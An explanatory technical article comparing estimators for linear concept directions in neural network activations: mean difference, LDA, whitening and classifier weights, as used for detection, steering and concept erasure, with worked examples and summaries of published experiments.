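# Choosing estimators for linear concept directions in neural network activations

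## What a concept direction is and what it is used for

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's activation space that represents one concept, such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or the French language. Researchers estimate these vectors from examples labelled for the concept and use them for detection and steering. Detection uses the vector to score how strongly the concept is present in what the network is processing. Steering adds the vector to the network's activations as it runs, to push the output towards the concept or away from it. Neither changes the network's weights, and both take little compute. However, different estimation methods can produce quite different vectors from the same labelled examples.

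### Activations, labelled examples and linearity

A language model passes text through a stack of layers as tokens (words or pieces of words). After each layer, every token has an activation h, a list of d numbers, where d is often several thousand. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, researchers usually take h from the residual stream, which is the token's input embedding plus everything the blocks up to that layer have added to it.

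Researchers define a concept with labelled examples. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) collected 512 texts per concept, half with the concept and half without, ran each text through the network and stored the activations. An exchange in which the assistant correctly names the capital of France counts as an example of truthfulness. The experimenter also has to choose which layer and token position to read activations from. Many studies use the last token, but the right position depends on the concept. For example, whether a model is complying with a request tends to show in the first words of its reply.

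The linear representation hypothesis holds that a single vector can represent a concept. The idea goes back to word embeddings, in which the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that networks represent some of them that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, language models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can describe. The problem with the weak version is that no counterexample can refute it.

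Lee and colleagues would therefore test the hypothesis one feature at a time, for a stated model, layer and dataset. The result can depend on how the feature is defined. In the activations of a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished white stones from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours".

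### A model of where activations come from

To compare estimators one needs some account of what they are estimating. The usual one is additive:

h = Σ_j z_j f_j + ε

Here f_j is the direction of feature j, z_j is the strength of that feature in the given text, and ε is whatever the features don't account for. (Σ with a subscript is a sum, and Σ alone will be a covariance matrix.) Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this form without the noise term and treat each z_j as a property of the text itself, such as being a question or being about dogs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also requires the strengths to be non-negative and only a few to be nonzero in any one text.

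There is some direct evidence for additivity. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The activations for the first two pictures summed to roughly the activations for the third. Ten further examples statistically supported this effect in the activations, but sums of the raw pixels did not show it.

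Most of what follows uses a two-dimensional example, with features borrowed from Garg and colleagues and numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The direction for "cat" is f_cat = (1, 0), and the direction for "happy" is f_happy = (0.6, 0.8). The value z_cat is 1 for a text about cats and 0 for any other text.

Activations are correlated when their coordinates rise and fall together. Suppose happiness has variance 1 both among cat texts and among the rest, and noise adds variance 0.1 to each coordinate. Happiness shifts both coordinates together. The within-class covariance Σ collects the variances and covariances among examples that share a label, so the difference between cat texts and the rest does not affect it. Here Σ has variances 0.46 and 0.74 and covariance 0.48, which gives a correlation of 0.82 between the two coordinates.

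Anisotropy means that activations vary far more in some directions than in others, often around a mean far from zero. One strong feature is enough to cause it. If a feature along the first axis has strength 10 in every text and everything else varies by about 1, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though they are opposite in everything that varies. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes the same symptom in real models, where embeddings of unrelated texts lie in a narrow cone.

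The degree of anisotropy differs a good deal between models. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that, after subtracting the mean, two directions out of 768 carry 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small. In Pythia-70m, the same share takes 309 directions out of 512. In the Qwen models, variance is spread out at the final layer but concentrated in one direction in the middle of the network. Newer and larger models are no more alike. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the token embeddings of six of them and finds GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

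In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the f_j cannot all be at right angles to each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

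Superposition causes interference, the part of a concept's score that comes from other features. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, so a neighbour active at strength 1 adds 0.31 to the score of a feature read along its own direction. Each of the two directions on the far side subtracts 0.81 at the same strength. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension d, so a space of several thousand dimensions has room for many more features, although there are limits on how many a linear score can separate. Elhage and colleagues said they were unsure how much of the geometry in their toy models carries over to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds to the definition of superposition the condition that some decoder must be able to recover each overlapping feature to a stated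 accuracy.

A confound is a feature other than the concept that differs on average between the two labelled sets. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the example of a classifier trained to recognise French, which may also learn to recognise text about men if the French text happens to be disproportionately about men. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns of the same problem in steering vectors.

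The additive model shows where the contamination enters. Write Δ for the mean difference, the mean activation of the examples with the concept minus the mean of those without, and δ_j for the gap in average strength of feature j between the two sets. If the noise averages out,

Δ = Σ_j δ_j f_j

Δ stays at (1, 0) if happiness has the same average in both sets, however much it varies within each. If the cat texts are happier by 0.5 on average, Δ becomes (1.3, 0.4), and we can't tell from the labels which part of that vector is about cats.

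### Reading a concept and adding it

Detection computes the score wᵀh, the projection of the activation h onto a vector w, and usually compares it with a threshold. Steering replaces h with h + a·v, where a sets the strength, and runs the later layers on the result. A strong enough push along almost any direction changes the model's output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) therefore compares steering directions at strengths that cause equal side effects, measured as the average shift in the model's next-token predictions after unrelated sentences.

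In the cat example, w and v should be different vectors. Reading with f_cat gives a score of z_cat + 0.6 z_happy, so a cheerful text without a cat in it scores well above zero. Reading with w = (1, −0.75) gives exactly z_cat, because this vector is perpendicular to f_happy. But w equals about 1.56 f_cat − 0.94 f_happy, so adding it to an activation puts in cat and also takes out a good deal of happiness, whereas adding f_cat changes only cat. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), who met the same problem in brain recordings, call a vector that reads cleanly a filter and one that adds cleanly a pattern in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

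A vector added to an activation and a vector used to read a score from it respond differently to a change of units. Similarly, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies a distance by 100 and divides a price per unit of length by 100, so their product, the total cost, stays the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this point for activations. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates so that an activation h becomes Ah, an added vector v becomes Av. A reading vector w must become A⁻ᵀw (the transposed inverse of A applied to w) to keep the score the same: (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀAh = wᵀh. The two kinds of vector are easy to confuse because both are stored as arrays of d numbers.

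The same rule shows which kind of vector each estimator produces. The mean difference Δ becomes AΔ, so it behaves as an added vector. The covariance Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, so the direction of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), Σ⁻¹Δ, becomes A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ and behaves as a reading vector. Converting one kind into the other requires choosing an inner product, which is a rule for measuring angles and lengths. Anyone who steers with a classifier's weights has chosen the ordinary dot product, usually without saying so.

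A trained network comes with one particular set of coordinates, so it is fair to ask why other sets should matter. Yao and colleagues accept that a network's geometry is a fact about that network, but they ask for evidence that it is stable across training runs before anyone draws a wider conclusion from it. Park and colleagues doubt the ordinary dot product for a more specific reason. At the final layer, training constrains only the products between activations and the vectors of the output words, so applying any invertible matrix to the activations and making the compensating change to the word vectors gives the same model. In their account, each concept has two vectors at that layer, one tied to measurement and one to intervention, and a suitable inner product maps one onto the other.

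The angle between the two vectors in practice has to be measured, because the theory allows almost any angle. Garg and colleagues construct a set of linearly readable features in which every feature's reading vector is nearly perpendicular to the direction that represents it. They also prove that the two must almost coincide if all these vectors have length close to 1 and the readout is nearly exact.

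### The estimators

The table gives the formula for each common estimator. μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the examples with and without the concept, y_i is the label of example i, b is an offset, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. Every estimator requires a choice of layer and token position, and a steering vector also requires a choice of strength.

| Estimator | Formula | Required inputs | Tuning choices |
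|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Δ = μ₁ − μ₀ | The two class means | None |
| LDA | Σ⁻¹Δ | Class means and an invertible Σ, hence more examples than dimensions | None |
| Whitened | Σ^(−1/2)Δ, applied to Σ^(−1/2)h | Class means and an invertible covariance | Which texts supply the covariance; how to treat directions with almost no variance |
| Ridge-regularized | w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ | Class means and Σ, which need not be invertible | λ |
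| Logistic regression | The w that minimises total log-loss of y_i given wᵀh_i + b, plus α‖w‖² | Every labelled activation | Penalty α; scaling of the inputs |
| Sparse | As logistic regression, with α‖w‖₁ as the penalty; or a mean difference limited to k units of a sparse autoencoder | Every labelled activation; for the second form, also a trained autoencoder | α or k; the choice of autoencoder |

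The first four rows use only Δ and a covariance. LDA corrects the mean difference for the spread within each class, and no other score separates Gaussian classes with equal covariance better. Whitening changes coordinates so that activations have equal variance in every direction, then takes the mean difference. If the whitening uses Σ, the resulting score is ΔᵀΣ⁻¹h, which is the LDA score. But mapping the whitened vector back to the original coordinates as a displacement gives Δ, so "the whitened direction" is ambiguous unless we say whether it is used to score activations or to shift them.

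Most experiments have fewer examples than dimensions, so Σ has no inverse. Ridge regularization fixes this by adding λ to every variance. The direction approaches the mean difference as λ grows and, if Σ is invertible, the LDA direction as λ shrinks. Raw values of λ do not carry over between models, so Sadeghi and Becker express them in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In their experiments, τ was about 0.01 for a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 for a Gemma model.

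Logistic regression fits the boundary between the classes directly. It arrives at the LDA direction when given unlimited data from Gaussian classes with equal covariance. When there are few examples in many dimensions, a flat boundary can often separate the training set perfectly. In that case, as the regularization penalty shrinks, the solution approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Von Rütte and colleagues rescaled every activation to length 1 before fitting because this slightly improved accuracy. The sparse estimators assume that only a few coordinates matter, either raw coordinates of h or units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary.

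### Scoring a detector

Two related numbers measure how well a direction detects. The first, d′, is the distance between the class means along w in units of the within-class standard deviation along w:

d′ = wᵀΔ / √(wᵀΣw)

The second, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random example with the concept scores above a random example without it. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 when the scores separate the two groups perfectly. Neither measure depends on the length of w or on a threshold.

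For Gaussian classes with equal covariance each number determines the other. Draw one example from each class and subtract the scores. The result is Gaussian with mean wᵀΔ and, since two independent variances add, variance 2wᵀΣw. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, a d′ of 2 to 0.92 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98. Outside the Gaussian case the formula is an approximation, and can be a poor one if one class has a long tail.

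In the cat example, with Gaussian happiness and noise and no confound, the mean difference (1, 0) has d′ = 1.47 and AUROC 0.85. The LDA direction has d′ = 2.59 and AUROC 0.97. It is proportional to (1, −0.65) rather than (1, −0.75), which would cancel happiness completely, because LDA also takes the noise into account.

Testing how well a direction steers a model requires measuring the model's behaviour, such as how much more often it gives true answers after its activations are pushed along the direction. Neither number measures this. Von Rütte and colleagues found that the directions that detected a concept most accurately were not always the best for steering.

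### Which direction is the true one

An estimator can target one of two directions. One is the direction that generates the data, which is f_c for the concept c in the additive model. The other is the direction along which changing the activations alters the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues describe this as the difference between the formation and the use of a representation, and complain that the literature often conflates the two. A successful detector is evidence that the network has formed a representation, but it cannot establish that later layers use it.

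Many directions pass a crude test of the behavioural candidate. To first order, adding a·v changes any output quantity by a·gᵀv, where g is the gradient of that quantity with respect to h, so every v with a sizeable component along g has an effect. Park and colleagues also require that the push change the target concept without changing the concepts that can vary independently of it. Suppose that the later layers in the cat example read happiness exactly, with the vector (0, 1.25). A push that doesn't change happiness must then be perpendicular to (0, 1.25), so it must be a multiple of (1, 0), which is f_cat. The two candidates therefore give the same direction in this example.

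They differ if a feature is present in the network's activations but has little effect on its output. Quemy shifted the final-layer activations of GPT-2 small by equal distances along different directions and measured how much the next-token distribution changed, in nats (a unit of information). The average change was 0.12 nats for the eight directions of greatest variance, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their influence on the output. This shows that the directions along which activations vary most can have very little effect on the output. High-variance directions are not labelled concepts, however, so the experiment doesn't test any estimator in the table.

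The two candidates also call for different experiments. Experimenters can check an estimate directly against the generating direction only in synthetic data, where they choose f_c, because nobody observes f_c in a trained language model. They can measure behaviour in a real model, but the result depends on the prompts, the strength of the push and the side effects they will accept. An estimator can rank first in one kind of experiment and last in the other without either result being wrong.

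## The case for the mean difference

People who favour the mean difference want a vector that describes how activations move. If two sets of texts differ in one concept and are otherwise alike on average, Δ is the average displacement of an activation when the concept appears. A classifier's weights instead describe how best to tell the two sets apart, and may be nonzero on coordinates that the concept doesn't affect.

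Two papers from 2023 did much to establish this preference for language models. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected attention heads while a LLaMA model answered questions. Shifting along the mean difference between true and false answers made the model more truthful than shifting along the weights of a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on activations). In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark compared directions estimated from simple true and false statements. The mean difference classified statements about as well as logistic regression, but adding it to the activations had a larger effect on which statements the model treated as true.

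### Filters and patterns

The oldest argument for Δ comes from neuroimaging. Haufe and colleagues obtain the filter from a backward model, which predicts the concept from the measurements, and the pattern from a forward model, which predicts the measurements from the concept. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a function originates, and a filter can be badly misleading about that.

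To compute the pattern, regress each coordinate of h separately on the label y, which is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest. The slopes form the vector

p = Cov(h, y) / Var(y)

If a share q of the examples have the concept, the numerator is q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀) and the denominator is q(1 − q), so p equals Δ for any q. With labels of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, p would be Δ/2. The derivation doesn't assume Gaussian classes or equal covariances. Correlations between coordinates don't affect the result either, because each regression involves only one coordinate.

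Multiplying a filter by the covariance turns it back into a pattern. For LDA, ΣΣ⁻¹Δ = Δ. Multiplying the LDA filter by the covariance of all the examples pooled together, Σ + q(1 − q)ΔΔᵀ, gives a longer vector in the same direction. In the cat example, the LDA filter is (1, −0.65), and multiplying it by Σ gives about (0.15, 0), a multiple of f_cat. The filter gives the second coordinate a large negative weight only because that helps cancel the happiness in the first coordinate. Cat texts and other texts have the same average second coordinate, so the negative weight does not mean that cats lower it.

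Neuroscientists use this conversion for that reason. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to decoders of magnetic brain recordings, whose raw weights can be nonzero for sources with no relevant signal. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, find the same pair of vectors in a sparse autoencoder. Each encoder row is a filter because it computes how active a unit is, and the corresponding decoder column is a pattern because it adds the unit's contribution back into the activation.

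Treating Δ, the pattern of the label, as the direction of the concept requires an assumption. Fel and colleagues state that, in the data used for the estimate, the concept must vary independently of the other features and of the noise. In the additive model, every other feature then drops out of Δ. The same logic justifies interpreting the difference between two group averages in a randomised trial as the effect of the treatment. Real datasets often violate the assumption, and this affects LDA too, since it starts from the same Δ.

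### Erasing a concept

Another way to locate a concept is to find what must be removed to make it unreadable. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the class means are equal. The "if" direction follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear predictor's expected loss is at least as large as the loss it would have if we replaced every example with its class mean. When the class means are equal, the predictor gives the same output for all of them, so always guessing that output does at least as well.

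An edit that replaces h with Ph + b therefore erases a binary concept exactly when PΔ = 0. Some edits remove a single direction by subtracting (gᵀh)v from h, where gᵀv = 1. Fel and colleagues show that the result has zero covariance with the label only if v is parallel to Δ. The vector g, which determines how much to subtract, can be any vector that satisfies gᵀv = 1. Projecting out a unit filter u instead leaves a mean difference of Δ − (uᵀΔ)u, which another classifier can use unless u is parallel to Δ.

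In the cat example, projecting out the LDA direction leaves a mean difference of (0.30, 0.46), and a new detector using what remains has an AUROC of 0.64. Projecting out Δ instead leaves only the second coordinate, and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

An older erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a classifier, projects its weights out of the activations and repeats. Belrose and colleagues compared it with their own method, LEACE, by using each to remove information about 18 parts of speech from the activations of the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. We would expect this if each classifier's weights pick out only one of the ways to read the concept from the activations.

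LEACE relies only partly on the mean difference. It subtracts along the pattern but uses the filter for g, so it removes only the filter's estimate of the concept. With equal numbers of cat texts and others, LEACE and an orthogonal projection along Δ both erase the concept. The projection deletes the whole first coordinate, including its information about happiness, and changes the activations by 0.71 in mean square. LEACE uses g = (1, −0.65) and changes them by 0.40.

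The gap can be large in real models. Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its text-prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, a similar eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69. So the erasure argument supports Δ as the direction to remove and the filter as the measure of how much to remove.

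"Unreadable" has a narrow meaning in this theorem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the class means are equal. Suppose that every example without the concept scores 0, while 90% of examples with it score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both means are 0, yet a random example with the concept outscores one without it 90% of the time. Nonlinear classifiers may also recover a concept after linear erasure.

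### Shifting activations

Erasing a concept can be the wrong way to steer a model. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text, and so might produce more toxic text. The paper instead derives the smallest edit that moves the examples of one class so that their mean matches the mean of the other. It allows any affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by a shift) and measures the size of an edit by the average squared distance that an activation moves. The solution is a translation by the mean difference, Δ. Moving examples from "without" to "with" means replacing h with h + Δ.

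Every map that meets the condition has an average displacement of Δ. The mean squared displacement equals |Δ|² plus the variance of the displacement across examples, so it is smallest when every example moves by the same vector. The same argument works for any inner product.

Singh and colleagues also solve the problem while requiring the covariances of the two classes to match after the edit. The best map then multiplies the centred activation by a matrix that depends on both covariances. For Gaussian classes, this is also the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. If the covariances are already equal, the matrix is the identity and the map reduces to a translation by Δ. If they differ, that translation still matches the means but not the covariances. In their experiments, steering with affine maps helped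 with gender bias in predicting professions, dialect bias in sentiment classification, and toxic text generation.

Matching the means doesn't guarantee anything about what later layers do with the shifted activation. Nora Belrose addressed this problem in a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI, partly to explain Marks and Tegmark's results. Suppose the later layers use a score βᵀh for the concept, where we don't know β. Belrose assumes only that this score, with a suitable offset, predicts our labels better than a constant does. This allows for the possibility that our labels are noisy or that the model uses a related concept instead of ours.

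It follows that βᵀΔ > 0. Otherwise the examples with the concept would score no higher on average than the others, and by the Jensen argument a constant would do at least as well. Adding Δ therefore raises every score that meets the assumption. Conversely, every β with βᵀΔ > 0 meets the assumption after suitable rescaling, so adding any direction not parallel to Δ lowers some qualifying score, which makes Δ the best choice in the worst case.

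In the cat example, β = (1, 3) qualifies because βᵀΔ = 1, even though it mostly measures happiness. Adding Δ raises the score by 1, but adding the LDA direction (1, −0.65) lowers it by 0.95.

The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, since β can have an arbitrarily small component along Δ. If we knew β, the most effective push of a given length would be along β. The set of qualifying scores is also very wide and includes poor detectors like the one above. Planning for the worst of them is reasonable if we know almost nothing about the later layers, but less so if we have evidence about what information those layers use.

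None of these theorems requires balanced sets, because they all concern the labels. If the cat texts are also happier, removing Δ still makes the label linearly unreadable and adding Δ still matches the means, but both edits also change happiness.

### Tests in image networks

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared filters and patterns in three image classifiers, using concepts they could insert or remove. They stamped a date onto 1% of the melanoma images in a skin cancer dataset, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group, and generated cartoon birds in which a single body part defined each class. They could run a network on the same image with and without the concept and use the change in activations as the true direction.

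In every convolutional layer of the VGG16 network, on all three datasets, the mean difference had a higher cosine with the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine (a linear classifier that maximises the gap between classes). The classifier's weights separated the images better. The comparison of cosines somewhat favours the mean difference by design, because the true direction is the average change between paired images, which is itself a mean difference. But the estimate came from unpaired images, so the result does show that other variation in the images didn't move it far from the true direction.

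In a more practical test, the experimenters tried to make the networks stop relying on the inserted concept. They fine-tuned each network with a penalty on the gradient of its output along the concept vector, then inserted the concept into every test image and measured accuracy. The table compares the mean difference with the best of four filters (lasso, logistic regression, ridge regression and the support vector machine).

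| Network | Inserted concept | No correction | Best filter | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| VGG16 | Date stamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet18 | Brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18 | Date stamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Date stamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The mean difference performs best in five of the six comparisons. For the exception, ResNet18 with brightness, Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may correlate with the brightness direction. In one of the five successes, correcting ResNet18 for the date stamp, the mean difference reduced accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76, whereas no filter reduced it below 0.82. All the vectors gave similar accuracy for sticking plasters, a concept that occurs naturally in the skin images.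 Before correction, the plasters had barely affected accuracy in ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0.

The cartoon birds allowed a check on TCAV, a common method for testing whether a network uses a concept. TCAV measures the fraction of images for which a small step along the concept vector raises the class score. A fraction of 0.5 indicates no influence. Since one body part defined each class and everything else was random, the networks had to use that part, and a good vector should give a fraction far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the mean difference gave the most extreme result possible, while the filters gave less extreme results. In ResNet18, every vector gave the most extreme result possible.

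Pahde and colleagues limit their recommendation of the mean difference, saying that filters may be the better choice for determining whether a concept is present.

### From the filter to the principal component

The mean difference is also one point on a continuous scale that starts at the LDA direction. For a unit vector v, let G = vᵀΔ be the gap between the class means, V the variance of the score vᵀh over all examples, and R² the squared correlation between the score and the label. With classes of equal size,

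R² = G² / (4V)

The LDA direction maximises R². The mean difference maximises R²V, because that product is G²/4 and G is largest when v points along Δ. Continuum regression, which statisticians introduced in 1990, maximises R²V^γ. It gives the LDA direction at γ = 0 and the mean difference at γ = 1. As γ grows, it approaches the first principal component, which is the direction of greatest variance.

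In the cat example, the LDA direction has an R² of 0.63 and a variance of 0.28, while the mean difference has an R² of 0.35 and a variance of 0.71. The first principal component is 46° from f_cat and only 7° from f_happy, so weighting variance too heavily produces a direction for a different concept.

Fel and colleagues tested this scale on Waterbirds, a set of images of water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. In their version, the background perfectly predicts the type of bird in the training images, so a classifier can label those images correctly while ignoring the bird. They estimated a direction for the background at each γ from separate validation images. They then trained classifiers on the frozen activations of an image network, with a penalty for using that direction, and measured each classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

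Accuracy was lowest at the filter end of the scale, at about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one, which was lower than with an ordinary logistic probe. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and fell as the direction approached the principal component. For the nonlinear classifier, accuracy at γ = 1.5 was about 1.5 points higher than with the mean difference.

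The pattern argument predicts the poor result at γ = 0. If changing the background moves the activation by a multiple of f, a linear classifier with weights w ignores the background only if wᵀf = 0. Requiring w to be perpendicular to the filter doesn't ensure this. Activations also hardly vary along a filter, so the penalty has little effect there, and the classifier can still use the background through coordinates that vary more.

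But Fel and colleagues describe the mean difference as one of a broad plateau of directions that work about equally well, and they use it because it has a closed formula. Their experiment also tests which direction to penalise in training, rather than which vector to add to a running model.

### Probes of reasoning in language models

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared filters and patterns in language models on a large scale in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They then copied single activations from this reasoning into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. They labeled an activation "recovering" if the direct answer was then correct and "failed" if it wasn't.

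They trained logistic probes to tell the two kinds apart, one for each task at three layers of each model, 150 in all. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance of the activations gave a pattern whose median cosine with the mean difference was 0.99. For a least-squares probe this cosine would be exactly 1 by algebra. The identity holds only approximately for the penalised logistic probes used here, so the result shows that the approximation is good in practice. The weights themselves had a median cosine with the pattern of 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen. These low cosines are more informative, because they show that the choice between the filter (the weights) and the pattern matters a great deal in these models.

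The mean difference was also more stable than the probe weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between those two was 0.99 for the mean difference, compared with 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen for the weights. However, each estimate used thousands of activations, and the mean difference is much noisier with few examples.

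Their steering experiments show that two kinds of activation can differ in a highly reproducible way across a whole task even when no single steering vector helps on every question. For each question, they took the mean of its recovering activations, subtracted half the mean of its failed ones, and rotated the last activation of the direct prompt to point along the result. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in LLaMA and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. Finding these directions requires knowing the correct answers, so the method doesn't yet work on new questions. When they instead steered with the average of the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% in LLaMA and 50% in Qwen, no better than without steering. This averaged vector isn't quite Δ, since it subtracts only half of the failed mean.

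## The case for LDA and whitening

The mean difference, Δ, doesn't account for how activations vary among examples that share a label. This variation matters for detection because a detector has to classify single texts rather than averages. LDA gives the direction along which the two classes overlap least, often by using one part of the activation to cancel noise in another. Even people who steer with the mean difference may prefer an adjusted version for detection. Sadeghi and Becker point out that Marks and Tegmark, who favoured Δ for steering, also used a covariance-adjusted Δ as a probe.

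### Two derivations

Ronald Fisher proposed the first derivation in 1936. A direction w gives each activation a score wᵀh. If a share q of the examples have the concept, the between-class variance of the score is q(1 − q)(wᵀΔ)² and the within-class variance is wᵀΣw. Leaving out the constant q(1 − q), their ratio is

J(w) = (wᵀΔ)² / (wᵀΣw)

which is d′ squared. To maximise it, substitute u = Σ^(1/2)w and write m for Σ^(−1/2)Δ. The ratio becomes (uᵀm)² / (uᵀu). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most mᵀm, and it reaches that value when u is parallel to m. Undoing the substitution gives w ∝ Σ^(−1/2)m = Σ⁻¹Δ. The highest d′ that any direction can achieve is therefore √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ), known as the Mahalanobis distance between the classes.

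This argument uses only means and covariances, so it doesn't require Gaussian classes. But it covers only linear scores, ranked by d′.

The second derivation assumes more and proves more. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ. The log density of each class contains the term −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which cancels when we subtract one from the other:

log p₁(h) − log p₀(h) = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ̄)

where μ̄ is the midpoint between the class means. Adding log(q/(1 − q)) gives the log-odds that a text has the concept. The Bayes-optimal rule, which makes the fewest errors of any rule, says "present" whenever the log-odds are positive. The class proportions affect only the threshold, not the direction. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this score also gives the highest detection rate for any given rate of false alarms, so no other score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC.

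Logistic regression models the log-odds as wᵀh + b. Under the Gaussian model, the true log-odds have this form, with w = Σ⁻¹Δ. Expected log-loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so with unlimited data and no penalty, logistic regression recovers both the direction and the length of Σ⁻¹Δ.

LDA and logistic regression can disagree when the log-odds are linear but the classes aren't Gaussian. Suppose two independent coordinates have exponential distributions, and the concept raises the mean of the first from 1 to 2 and the mean of the second from 1 to 4. The true log-odds give them weights of 0.5 and 0.75, and logistic regression finds these weights. LDA with equally sized classes gives them 0.40 and 0.35, putting more weight on the less informative coordinate because the other has a much larger variance.

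### Cancelling shared noise

In an example with two coordinates, Δ = (2, 0), each coordinate has a within-class variance of 1, and their within-class correlation is 0.8. The concept doesn't change the mean of the second coordinate, so the mean difference uses only the first, where the class means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1. This gives d′ = 2 and an AUROC of 0.92.

For LDA we need the inverse of Σ:

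Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]

Multiplying by Δ gives (5.56, −4.44), which is proportional to (1, −0.8). When projected onto this vector, the class means are still 2 apart, but the within-class variance is now 1 + 0.64 − 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36. The standard deviation is 0.6, so d′ is 2/0.6 = 3.33 and the AUROC is 0.99. With equal classes and the best threshold, the error rate falls from 16% to 5%. The angle between the LDA direction and Δ is about 39° (cosine 0.78).

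Noise-cancelling headphones work in a similar way. An outside microphone picks up the noise but not the music, and the headphones subtract its signal. Here, the second coordinate is correlated with the noise in the first but doesn't depend on the concept. If the noise in the second coordinate is n, the best linear prediction of the noise in the first is 0.8n, which LDA subtracts. For example, suppose the class means are (0, 0) without the concept and (2, 0) with it, and a text without the concept has activation (1.6, 2). The mean difference scores it 1.6, which is above the midpoint of 1, and so misclassifies it. LDA scores it 1.6 − 0.8 × 2 = 0, the same as an average text without the concept.

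Each class forms a tilted ellipse. The variance is 1.8 along its long axis, (1, 1), and 0.2 along its short axis, (1, −1). Δ is the sum of these two vectors, so half of its squared length lies along each axis. But the gap between the means is 3.16 standard deviations along the short axis and only 1.05 along the long one. LDA divides each component by its variance, which turns the direction towards the short axis. The boundary between the classes runs along (0.8, 1), tilted the same way as the ellipses, whereas the mean difference gives a vertical boundary that cuts through them.

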